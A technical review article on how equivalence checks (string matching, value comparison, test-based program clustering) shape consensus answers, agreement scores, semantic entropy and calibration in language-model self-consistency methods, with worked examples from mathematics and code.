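# Answer-equivalence checking in consensus methods: how string matching and test-based comparison change what agreement means

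## How consensus methods turn repeated sampling into an answer and a confidence

To get a more reliable answer from a large language model, consensus methods ask it the same question many times and return the most common answer. The model draws each word or word-piece from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question can reason differently and reach different answers. If most runs reach the same answer, that is some evidence that it is right. The share of runs that reach it can also serve as a rough measure of confidence, and a user may reasonably decline to act on an answer that only a third of the runs support.

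Consensus methods need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, called the *equivalence check*. This rule is often described only briefly. "25" and "25 miles" clearly agree as answers to a question about distance, but agreement is harder to judge between two algebraic expressions, and much harder between two computer programs.

### The procedure

The best-known consensus method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Researchers had already found that models do better on reasoning problems when the prompt leads them to write out their working before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The usual practice was to take the likeliest next word-piece at every step, which gives a single response. Self-consistency replaces that one response with many random ones:

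1. Draw N responses to the same prompt from the same model. Wang and colleagues drew 40.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and set the reasoning aside.
3. Compare the extracted answers using an equivalence check.
4. Put the answers that count as the same into one *cluster*.
5. Return an answer from the largest cluster, the *consensus answer*. If the user wants a confidence, report that cluster's share of the N responses.

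In one of the paper's problems, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the stops? The single most likely response from Google's PaLM-540B model left out the 15 miles and gave 40. Two of the sampled responses used different calculations (60 − 20 − 15 and 45 − 20) and both reached 25, the correct answer. If ten samples gave 25 six times, 40 three times and 45 once, the consensus answer would be 25, with a confidence of 0.6.

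In symbols, the consensus answer is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the answer from response $i$ and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The equals sign in that formula is the equivalence check. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is", and for commonsense questions they took the whole string after those words. So even in the original method the rule varied with the task.

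The most common answer is likely to be a good one if correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to arrive at the same answer while mistaken ones scatter, as Wang and colleagues hypothesised. This assumption about how models err can fail, but it held well enough in their tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, taking the most common answer raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-normalised probability for the response gave 74.1%, so the plain count did no worse there.

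### Plurality and majority

Wang and colleagues' rule is a *plurality* vote, although they and much of the later literature call it a majority vote. It picks the answer with the most votes, whether or not that is more than half of them. A strict *majority* vote would return no answer if the largest cluster held four responses out of ten.

Whether wrong responses agree with each other can make a very large difference to a plurality vote. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026), the vote uses nine responses drawn at random from a stored pool of 20, eight of which are correct and identical. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time. Majority voting, which needs more than half of the nine responses to agree, is right 20.5% of the time in both cases.

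Real samples show the same effect. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 responses from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems but made up more than half of the responses on only 20%. For the more recent reasoning models that Gui and colleagues studied, plurality accuracy exceeded strict-majority accuracy by a median of 5.78 percentage points.

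This matters because the equivalence check also determines whether *wrong* answers count as agreeing with one another. If it groups several different mistakes together, the combined cluster may outvote the correct one, even though the correct cluster is unchanged.

Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples N grows, the plurality answer converges to the model's most likely answer, provided there is a single one, so more samples will not correct the vote if that answer is wrong. When N is small, votes can also tie. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports ties in 7.5% of its runs on AIME, a mathematics contest with open-ended answers, and in 0.8% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Some studies break ties at random and others use a fixed order, but the choice made almost no difference to the results in that paper.

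### Agreement and semantic entropy

*Agreement* is the size of the largest cluster divided by N. Wang and colleagues noticed that it correlated with accuracy on GSM8K and suggested using low agreement as a sign of low model confidence.

Agreement is an estimate made from a limited sample. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, work out how far it can be off. Let $p$ be the probability that a single response gives a particular answer. Treat the observed share of that answer as a confidence, and score it by its squared distance from 1 if the answer is correct and from 0 if it is wrong. The expected score is then

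$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (p - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is sampling error. With $p = 0.6$ and ten samples it is 0.024, so the observed share will typically miss $p$ by about 0.15 in either direction; with 40 samples the typical miss is about 0.08. The second term belongs to the model, and no amount of sampling reduces it. (The formula applies to an answer fixed in advance. Choosing the largest cluster after the draw tends to push the reported share up a little.)

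The equivalence check affects this formula by changing $p$. If a check counts "25" and "25 miles" as different answers, the probability that a sample lands in the "25" cluster is lower, and more samples only give a more precise estimate of that lower probability.

Agreement also doesn't reflect how responses are distributed outside the largest cluster. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) compare two distributions over ten possible answers. The top answer has 50% of the responses in both, so agreement is 0.50 in both. In the first, the runner-up has 49%, while in the second, the other nine answers share the rest equally. They therefore also test an entropy-based measure and the gap between the top two shares, which is 0.01 in the first case and about 0.44 in the second.

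Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, is the entropy of the distribution over clusters:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of cluster $c$. It is zero when every response falls in one cluster and grows as responses spread over more of them, so high entropy means low confidence. The original version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the responses in each cluster. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also give a "discrete" version in which $p_c$ is simply the cluster's share of the N samples. That version needs nothing beyond the responses themselves, and they found that it performs about as well.

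Entropy and the top-two gap can give opposite rankings of certainty. For the two distributions from Lyu and colleagues, entropy (using natural logarithms) is about 0.76 for the near-tie and 1.79 for the scattered case, so the near-tie is more certain by entropy but much less certain by the gap. The better measure depends on whether a strong rival answer or a long tail of stray answers better predicts error, and Lyu and colleagues found that the best measure varied from model to model.

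### Calibration and ranking

A confidence can be good in two senses. One is *calibration*, which means that the stated confidences match how often the answers are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard example of a system that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8. If the system is calibrated, 80 of them should be correct.

The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

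$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Here is an invented case with 100 questions, using agreement as the confidence:

| Agreement | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

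The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09. Agreement overstates the chance of being right by nine percentage points on average.

The other sense is *ranking*, which is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table above, AUROC is about 0.74.

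A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it ignores agreement and reports the overall accuracy, 0.62, as its confidence for every question, its ECE is zero, a weakness of ECE that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every answer gets the same confidence. If it instead halves every agreement score, the order stays the same, so AUROC stays at 0.74, but ECE rises to 0.265. Some papers therefore use the *Brier score* instead, which penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The agreement scores in the table have a Brier score of 0.197, compared with 0.236 for the constant 0.62.

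Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, made the Brier score their main metric because ECE can look good merely when nearly all the predictions fall into one or two bins. Agreement also moves in steps, so with five samples it can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites this coarseness as a reason to judge agreement by AUROC instead.

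With an AUROC in the 0.70s, reducing errors can require a system to withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation at 0.71, a system that withholds doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% must also withhold 52% of its correct ones.

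### Exact matching is one check among several

In Henry's problem, suppose that two of the six correct responses end in "25 miles" and the other four in "25". Comparing raw strings then gives clusters of four, three, two and one. The consensus answer is still 25, but agreement drops from 0.6 to 0.4, although the model and its responses are the same. If the six correct responses were divided evenly, "25", "25 miles" and the wrong answer 40 would tie for first place with three responses each. Separating equivalent answers in this way is a false split; the opposite error, a false merge, puts different answers into one cluster.

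Exact matching is nearly useless for ordinary sentences. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but 0.33 if the two Paris answers are grouped together. To check equivalence, they use two-way entailment, in which a second, smaller language model puts two answers in the same cluster only if it judges that each, read together with the question, implies the other. When they labelled 300 responses by hand, this check was right on 92.7% of one dataset and 95.5% of another. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups responses by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning.

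A better check can help substantially. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning. Their check still makes mistakes. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The check put the year and the full date in separate clusters, and so flagged the model as making things up on that question. Whether the two answers are the same depends on how much precision the person asking needed.

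The choice of rule matters even for mathematical answers. Gui and colleagues processed the same stored responses to the MATH-500 problems in two ways. Voting accuracy was 54.92% when a mathematical checker parsed each response. When a simpler rule kept only the last boxed expression, 36.50% of the responses had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.36%. Much of that loss comes from extraction rather than comparison, but an answer that the extractor misses cannot join any cluster. In another collection of stored responses, 22.64% of the outputs were invalid. Counting them all as one shared wrong answer, instead of as abstentions, changed accuracy by up to 49.11 points, because it combined responses that shared only a failure to parse into a large bloc of votes.

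Programs are harder still to compare. Models sometimes write a short program as their working for a word problem, as in some of the prompts that Lyu and colleagues tested. An interpreter then runs the program to get a number, and the vote proceeds as before. But when the task is to write the program itself, there is no short final answer to extract. Two correct sorting functions can use different variable names and algorithms and share almost no text. Exact matching would put almost every sample in its own cluster, and agreement would be near 1/N however good the programs were. In the original self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues restricted their method to problems with a fixed set of answers, but added that it could in principle be extended given a good measure of whether two responses agree. For code, the obvious candidate is to run the programs on the same inputs and compare their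 outputs.

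## What makes an equivalence check faithful or unfaithful

Comparing strings and comparing program outputs are both ways to check whether two samples give the same answer. An equivalence check is *faithful* if it groups two answers exactly when they are the same answer for the task. In mathematics, two answers are the same if their values are equal, so a faithful check groups 1/2 with 0.5. Two programs are the same answer if they behave the same way on every valid input, even if they share little text.

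An equivalence check is unfaithful when it separates equivalent answers (a false split) or combines different ones (a false merge). *Functional Entropy* (2026), which studies confidence in generated code, calls these errors "false non-equivalence" and "false equivalence". Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, calls them under-merging and over-merging.

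It is easy to rule out one error and forget the other. Mouzouni's method converts each answer to a standard form before counting votes, and the formal definition requires equivalent answers to receive the same form. That forbids false splits only. A function that converted every answer to the word "answer" would satisfy the definition, and would find unanimous agreement on every question. (Mouzouni's appendix does treat over-merging as a failure, and recommends inspecting a sample of clusters by hand for both errors.)

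### Other meanings of "faithful"

The term "faithful equivalence check" does not seem to have an established definition, so the sense above is only a convention. The nearest published use is in *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which clusters hardware designs written by language models. *NoTB* links two designs only when a formal verification tool proves them equivalent, and describes the links as faithful to the individual proofs. This guards against false merges but leaves room for false splits, because the tool sometimes reaches no verdict and the designs stay unlinked.

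*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) calls a confidence score faithful if it stays the same when someone rewords the question or the answer without changing its meaning. The paper also uses "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that how often a model generates an answer matches its confidence that the answer is correct. That assumption is about the model, so it could fail even with a perfect equivalence check. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) is about whether a formal mathematical statement means the same as the sentence it translates.

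The faithfulness of an equivalence check is most likely to be confused with the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) examines whether self-consistency improves this kind of faithfulness along with accuracy. Whether a check is faithful is independent of whether the reasoning is. A model might guess that Henry rode 25 miles and then make up a calculation to fit, and a faithful check would still group its answer with every other 25. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) states explicitly that for mathematics and multiple choice, only the final answers count, whatever reasoning led to them.

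### Merging clusters never lowers agreement

False merges can raise agreement but never lower it, and false splits do the opposite. Merging two clusters with shares $p$ and $q$ of the samples creates one with share $p+q$ and leaves the others unchanged. Since $p+q$ is at least as large as either $p$ or $q$, the largest cluster cannot shrink, so agreement cannot fall. Splitting a cluster reverses this, so agreement cannot rise.

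Entropy cannot rise. Only the terms for the two merged clusters change, and the entropy before the merge minus the entropy after it is

$$-p\log p - q\log q + (p+q)\log(p+q) = p\log\frac{p+q}{p} + q\log\frac{p+q}{q} \ge 0.$$

Both fractions on the right are at least 1, so neither logarithm is negative. If neither cluster is empty, the drop is strictly positive. The same argument works when the shares are model probabilities instead of counts.

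In Henry's problem, merging "25 miles" with "25" not only restores agreement to 0.6 but also lowers entropy from 1.28 to 0.90.

Now compare an unfaithful check with a faithful one on the same samples. If the check makes only false splits, its clusters are fragments of the true ones, and merging the fragments recovers the true clusters. If it makes only false merges, each of its clusters is a union of true ones. Writing $A$ for agreement and $H$ for entropy,

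$$A_{\text{splits only}} \le A_{\text{faithful}} \le A_{\text{merges only}}, \qquad H_{\text{splits only}} \ge H_{\text{faithful}} \ge H_{\text{merges only}}.$$

False splits alone understate the true agreement, and false merges alone overstate it. Matta and colleagues describe the same directions for errors in their own clustering step. When a check makes both kinds of error, the agreement score can be too low or too high, or the errors may cancel and give the right score for the wrong cluster.

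The result doesn't extend to every measure of confidence. If four clusters have shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, merging the two clusters with shares of 0.2 leaves agreement at 0.5 but cuts the gap between the top two shares from 0.3 to 0.1, so the model looks less certain by that measure.

A more faithful check does not necessarily make the vote more accurate. Mouzouni proves that grouping the different forms of a correct answer cannot reduce its share, and points out that this can turn a losing correct answer into the winner. Grouping can help a wrong answer in the same way. Suppose the correct answer has 40% of the samples, all in one form, while a wrong answer has 30% as "1/2" and 30% as "0.5". String matching returns the correct answer, but only because it happens to split the wrong one, which can't be relied on. A faithful check returns the wrong answer, with agreement of 0.6, because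 the model gives that answer most often.

### String matching mostly splits, finite tests mostly merge

Two identical strings given in reply to the same question are nearly always the same answer, but the same answer is very often written as different strings. String matching therefore errs mainly by false splits, which count equivalent answers as different. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the error depends on the rule chosen for each dataset. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the paper parses the numbers, so 64, 64.0 and 64.00 are one answer. For the harder MATH problems, it tidies the typesetting code and then compares strings. This rule counts three ways of typesetting one half as a fraction as the same answer, but counts 0.5 as a different one. The paper acknowledges that this strict rule may mislabel equivalent forms.

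Mouzouni measures the effect of such splits on a method that returns a set of the most frequent answers, large enough that it will usually contain an acceptable one. Matching option letters instead of raw strings made the sets 38.9% smaller on tasks from BigBench and 21.0% smaller on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

String matching can also merge different answers because of an error before the comparison. An extractor that keeps only the first number reduces both "3 hours" and "3 minutes" to "3". Mouzouni's procedure for structured answers puts every parsing failure in a single "invalid" class. Grouping of this kind changed accuracy a lot in Gui and colleagues' stored responses.

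For programs, the check usually makes the opposite error, treating programs that behave differently as equivalent. No algorithm can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) therefore checks whether programs agree on a finite set of generated tests. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gives the usual definition: two programs are indistinguishable relative to a test set if they return the same output on every input in it. A program that squares its input and one that doubles it are indistinguishable on the inputs 0 and 2. Adding the input 3 distinguishes them, since one returns 9 and the other 6.

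Adding a test can split a cluster but can't join two, so by the merging result, agreement can only stay the same or fall as the test set grows. Agreement on tests is an upper bound on true agreement if all the inputs are valid, the programs are deterministic, and the check compares outputs correctly.

A single valid input that produces different outputs proves that two programs differ, but matching outputs on every tested input don't prove that they are equivalent. *Functional Entropy* uses test runs to validate a language model that judges whether programs are equivalent, and notes that these runs can reveal when the model wrongly judges two programs equivalent, but not when it wrongly judges them different.

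Alvanaki and colleagues show that the accuracy of accepted clusters can depend heavily on which tests are used to form them. Four language models supplied up to 20 hardware designs per task. The researchers accepted a task's largest cluster if it contained designs from all four models, then checked the accepted designs against the benchmark's own tests. When they clustered designs using tests written by Claude, 43% of the accepted clusters were correct, compared with 84% using tests from Gemini or GPT on the same designs. With formal proofs of equivalence, 94.7% were correct, or 18 of 19. On one encoder task, Claude's tests grouped four failing designs with sixteen passing ones because no test input made their outputs differ.

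There are two important cases in which tests split falsely:

- **Invalid inputs.** Suppose a task asks for the square root of a non-negative number. On the input −1, one correct program may stop with an error and another may return a "not a number" value. Neither has broken the specification, but their outputs differ. *ExeCRE* (2026) finds that when programs fail on generated inputs, the typical cause is a mismatch in input format or value range.
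- **Random outputs.** A program that shuffles a list can give different outputs on two runs with the same input, so a check that compares single runs may separate the program from an exact copy of itself.

Spurious counterexamples can eliminate the benefit of clustering. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) has a language model look for inputs on which two programs behave differently, then clusters programs using the results. Choosing from the largest cluster raised the share of programs that passed the benchmark's tests from 40.6% to 44.6%. Without the filter for spurious counterexamples, the share fell back to 40.6%.

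### Same answer, both correct, both incorrect

An equivalence check is meant to establish whether two answers are the same, not whether either is right, though the two are easy to confuse. The table compares some answers to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Both correct? | Both incorrect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" and "It's Paris" | Yes | Yes | No |
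| "Madrid" and "It's Madrid" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Madrid" and "Lyon" | No | No | Yes |
| "Paris" and "Madrid" | No | No | No |

If a question has only one correct answer, two correct responses must give the same answer, but two incorrect responses may give different ones. Correct responses can also differ when a question has several correct answers, as in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026).

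Samples that share an error belong in one cluster because agreement is supposed to measure how strongly the model favours an answer. If six samples out of ten say Madrid, the resulting confidence of 0.6 accurately measures the model's preference, even though Madrid is wrong. Splitting those six apart would require a check that can detect the wrong answer, which would make voting unnecessary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) depends on this kind of grouping to identify what it calls self-consistent errors, where the model's original wrong answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) groups programs in a similar way in its formal model, where incorrect programs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same errors.

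The answers "Madrid" and "Lyon" are alike only in being wrong. A cluster containing both has no single answer to return, and its share of the samples does not estimate the probability of either one.

Some methods nevertheless group by correctness. *UCoder* (2025), a method for training code models without labelled solutions, assumes that correct programs behave identically while incorrect ones fail in different ways. Yet its signature for each program records only whether the program passed or failed each test. If a test asks for 2 + 2, a program that returns 5 and one that returns 22 get the same entry. The signature therefore loses some of the diversity of wrong outputs that the method relies on.

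Mouzouni goes further on two of the benchmarks, grouping programs by whether they pass the tests and answers to factual questions by whether a judge model labels them correct. Those labels are reasonable for Mouzouni's purpose of evaluating a system against known answers, but they change what the vote measures. With only two groups, the larger one holds at least half the samples, so agreement can't fall below 0.5. And because all the wrong answers are now counted together, the correct answer needs a majority rather than just a plurality, a change that did a lot of harm in Gui and colleagues' example.

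Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, make the most direct argument that equivalence is not truth. They divide methods like semantic entropy into an operator, which compares pairs of answers, and an aggregator, which turns the comparisons into a score. Most research has focused on the aggregator, while the operator usually comes from a model built for another purpose. They tested several such operators, each on 1,000 pairs of answers. An entailment model gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, which points to false splits. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave 0.91 to pairs that differed in the key fact, which points to false merges.

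Their replacement is an encoder that reads the question with one answer and produces a vector. The similarity $s$ of two answers is the inner product of their vectors. Training uses sets of three answers to one question: two correct ones, $a$ and $a^+$, and an incorrect one, $a^-$. The loss for each set is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,a^-) - s(a,a^+) + 0.2\bigr),$$

so it reaches zero once the two correct answers are more similar to each other than $a$ is to the incorrect one, by a margin of at least 0.2.

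Because the training data use correctness as a stand-in for equivalence, the encoder might learn to recognise correct answers and fail to group two statements of the same mistake. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input and never has to predict one, and that correct answers are just a convenient supply of pairs known to mean the same thing. In their example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" score 0.975, and the same two sentences with Madrid in place of Paris score 0.980.

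The principle is sound, but the Madrid example suggests only that the encoder can group repetitions of one error, not that it can separate different errors, such as Madrid and Lyon. The loss doesn't directly reward that separation, because every comparison in it includes at least one correct answer. There is some indirect evidence that the encoder does separate them. Swapping it in raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, with the entropy formula unchanged. If the new encoder were merging unrelated errors on a large scale, many wrong answers would look confident and AUROC would probably have been lower.

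Two of their other experiments help show what a faithful check needs. In one, they trained the encoder only to pull equivalent answers together, not to push different answers apart. This training corresponds to a definition that forbids only false splits. With it, the measure they tested had an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.679 for the untrained encoder and 0.759 after full training. In the other, they removed the question from the encoder's input, and AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742. The loss is small, but it appeared in all 18 combinations, so the encoder compares answers better when it is given the question.

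### When matching is not transitive

Being the same answer is transitive, meaning that if $a$ is the same as $b$ and $b$ is the same as $c$, then $a$ is the same as $c$. Many practical checks are not transitive. Suppose a check counts two numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.05. Then 1.00 matches 1.04, and 1.04 matches 1.08, but 1.00 does not match 1.08. At least one of those three verdicts must be wrong, so a check that is not transitive cannot be faithful.

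It also leaves the clusters undefined until someone specifies how to build them. A common procedure takes the samples in order, compares each with the first member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if nothing matches. Say ten samples contain 1.00 three times, 1.04 twice, 1.08 three times and 2.00 twice:

| First of the three nearby values to appear | Resulting clusters | Agreement |
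|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | {1.00, 1.04}, {1.08}, {2.00} | 0.5 |
| 1.08 | {1.08, 1.04}, {1.00}, {2.00} | 0.5 |
| 1.04 | {1.00, 1.04, 1.08}, {2.00} | 0.8 |

All three rows contain the same samples in different orders, and the order changes both the agreement and the answer the vote returns.

Another option is to group two answers whenever a chain of matches connects them. This removes the dependence on order but risks very large false merges. For example, 26 answers spaced 0.04 apart would link 1.00 to 2.00. Requiring each new member to match every existing member of its cluster prevents long chains, but 1.04 could still join either neighbour, so order matters again. Rounding every number to one decimal place before comparing makes the check transitive but creates arbitrary boundaries. It separates 1.04 from 1.06 and groups 0.96 with 1.04.

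Rounding is transitive because it assigns each answer a single label and treats two answers as equivalent only if their labels are identical. Any check of that form is transitive, including string matching and exact comparison of program outputs on fixed tests. Transitivity can fail when a check judges each pair of answers separately.

Rules other than tolerances can also make matching intransitive, so that A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) accepts small numerical differences and also matches $x$ with $x/100$ and $100x$, to allow for percentages. This sensibly groups 0.5 with 50 when the second means 50%. But it also matches 50 with 5,000, although 0.5 does not match 5,000, and if the question asks for a number of people, 50 and 5,000 are different answers. A model judge's instructions can also include a tolerance, as in *Reliable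 Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which uses a grading prompt that accepts 6.69 as equivalent to 6.7.

For programs, missing outputs have a similar effect. *CoSPlay* (2026) treats an execution error as missing evidence, not as a conflict. Suppose program A returns 4 and 9 on two inputs, program B returns 4 and then crashes, and program C returns 4 and 7. B is compatible with both A and C, which contradict each other. CoSPlay separates A and C because it allows no observed conflict within a cluster, but that rule alone does not determine which cluster B belongs in.

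Similarity scores also have this problem. Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster when their similarity exceeds 0.5. Two unit vectors 50 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.64, so they would match. A third vector, another 50 degrees in the same direction, would match the second but not the first, because its similarity with the first is −0.17.

*Propaganda AI* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether two responses imply each other, treats this relation as transitive, and concludes that processing responses in sequence will group all those with the same meaning. Real sameness of meaning is transitive, but a model's separate verdicts on pairs may not be, because model judges make errors. Alvanaki and colleagues can follow chains of formal proofs without creating false merges, because if a sound tool proves A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, then A is equivalent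 to C.

If a check is not transitive, reshuffling the samples and clustering them again shows whether the result depends on their order. For checks based on similarity, Mouzouni recommends varying the threshold slightly to see whether the winning answer changes, and resampling the answers to see whether the clusters stay much the same. These tests detect instability, but a stable check can still be unfaithful. String matching would pass the reshuffling test every time, even though it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

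## Comparing mathematical answers by string, number and symbol

Suppose ten responses to one question give these final answers: 1/2 twice, 0.5, `\frac{1}{2}` and 0.50 once each, 2 four times, and 1/3 once. (The version with the backslash is LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas.) Five of the ten responses give one half, but in four different forms. Whether one half wins the vote depends on how many of those differences the equivalence check removes:

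| What the check compares | Votes for the largest clusters | Consensus answer | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw strings | 2: four; 1/2: two | 2 | 0.4 | 1.61 |
| Strings, with all fractions in one notation | 2: four; 1/2: three | 2 | 0.4 | 1.42 |
| The same, with decimals read as numbers | 2: four; 1/2: three; 0.5: two | 2 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| Values | one half: five; 2: four | one half | 0.5 | 0.94 |

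The partial repairs in the middle two rows lower the entropy but change neither the winner nor the agreement. The winner changes only when the check compares fractions with decimals by value. Even then, the answer one half gets exactly five of the ten votes, so a strict majority vote would return no answer.

In practice, checkers convert raw text to values in several steps. *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source library from Hugging Face, extracts an answer from the response, converts it into an expression for the algebra package SymPy, and compares it with a reference answer. Hugging Face built it for grading. Voting has no reference answer, so the checker must compare samples with one another, which makes some of the library's design choices riskier.

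### Extracting the answer

Math-Verify searches a response with a series of text patterns, starting with the most specific answer formats. If a pattern matches several times, the library works backward from the last match and keeps the first one it can convert to SymPy.

Reading more answer formats can change scores substantially. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH. The old checker required every response to end with one fixed sentence. Switching to Math-Verify raised the average score by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems per model. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually put the final answer in a LaTeX box, which the old checker could not read. Math-Verify also improved parsing and comparison, so extraction does not account for all of the average gain.

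An extractor can also create false agreement. If it keeps only the last whole number or decimal in each of the ten responses above, it turns 1/2 and `\frac{1}{2}` into 2. Then 2 wins with seven votes, although only four responses answered 2. No later step can undo this, because the extractor has discarded the rest of the fraction.

In multiple-choice questions, a loose pattern can match the word "A" at the start of a sentence and extract it as option A. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that an overly broad pattern can turn incidental prose into an answer, and recommends checking each extracted value against the allowed options. That check would not catch this error, since A is an allowed option. The pattern has to be more specific, for example by requiring the word "answer" before the letter.

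### Normalising notation and units

Normalisation rewrites different notations in one form. In the ten-sample example, it makes 1/2 and `\frac{1}{2}` match. A grading module in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* does this by rewriting a/b as a LaTeX fraction, and it also converts number words into digits. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues correct answers that checkers reject, including pairs as close as "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", or an interval ending in +∞ and the same interval ending in ∞.

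Rewriting an answer by pattern can change its mathematical meaning. ModelScope's module adds missing braces after a root sign and puts all the letters and digits that follow inside them. LaTeX typesets `\sqrt3x` as √3 · x, but the module turns it into √(3x). The old leaderboard checker made a cruder error when it parsed the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, as just 0. If it parsed the equations of other planes the same way, a vote would count them all as the same answer.

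The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) states that parsing a reference answer directly could alter the expression. Skywork's procedure therefore puts the reference answer in a LaTeX box before parsing it. The procedure also accepts an answer if its parsed text matches the reference, and runs Math-Verify's full comparison only if it doesn't.

Units are harder because removing them can cause both kinds of error. Math-Verify converts "10 cm" to 10, which correctly matches a bare "10" if the question asks for centimetres. But "10 m" also becomes 10, so it wrongly matches "10 cm". The equal answers "3 hours" and "180 minutes" become 3 and 180, which don't match. A check that converted units would handle both cases, but it would have to get the unit of a bare number from the question.

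Percentages raise the same difficulty. Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1, which correctly matches a response of 0.1. But for a "What percentage…?" question, one response may give "10%" and another "10". The conversion turns these into 0.1 and 10, creating a false split.

### Comparing numbers within a tolerance

Once both answers are numbers, a check can accept small differences. It might treat $a$ and $b$ as equal when

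$$|a-b| \le \varepsilon\,|b|,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the *relative tolerance*. This groups 1/3 with a rounded decimal such as 0.33333. It can also group whole numbers that are simply different. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on answers that were wrong by one. The checker rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, since 1 is then no more than 0.01% of the answer.

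Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems. If three responses give 12,000, three give 12,001 and four give 9,000, exact comparison returns 9,000 with agreement 0.4. The tolerant check groups 12,000 and 12,001 into one cluster of six and reports agreement 0.6, even though they are different answers.

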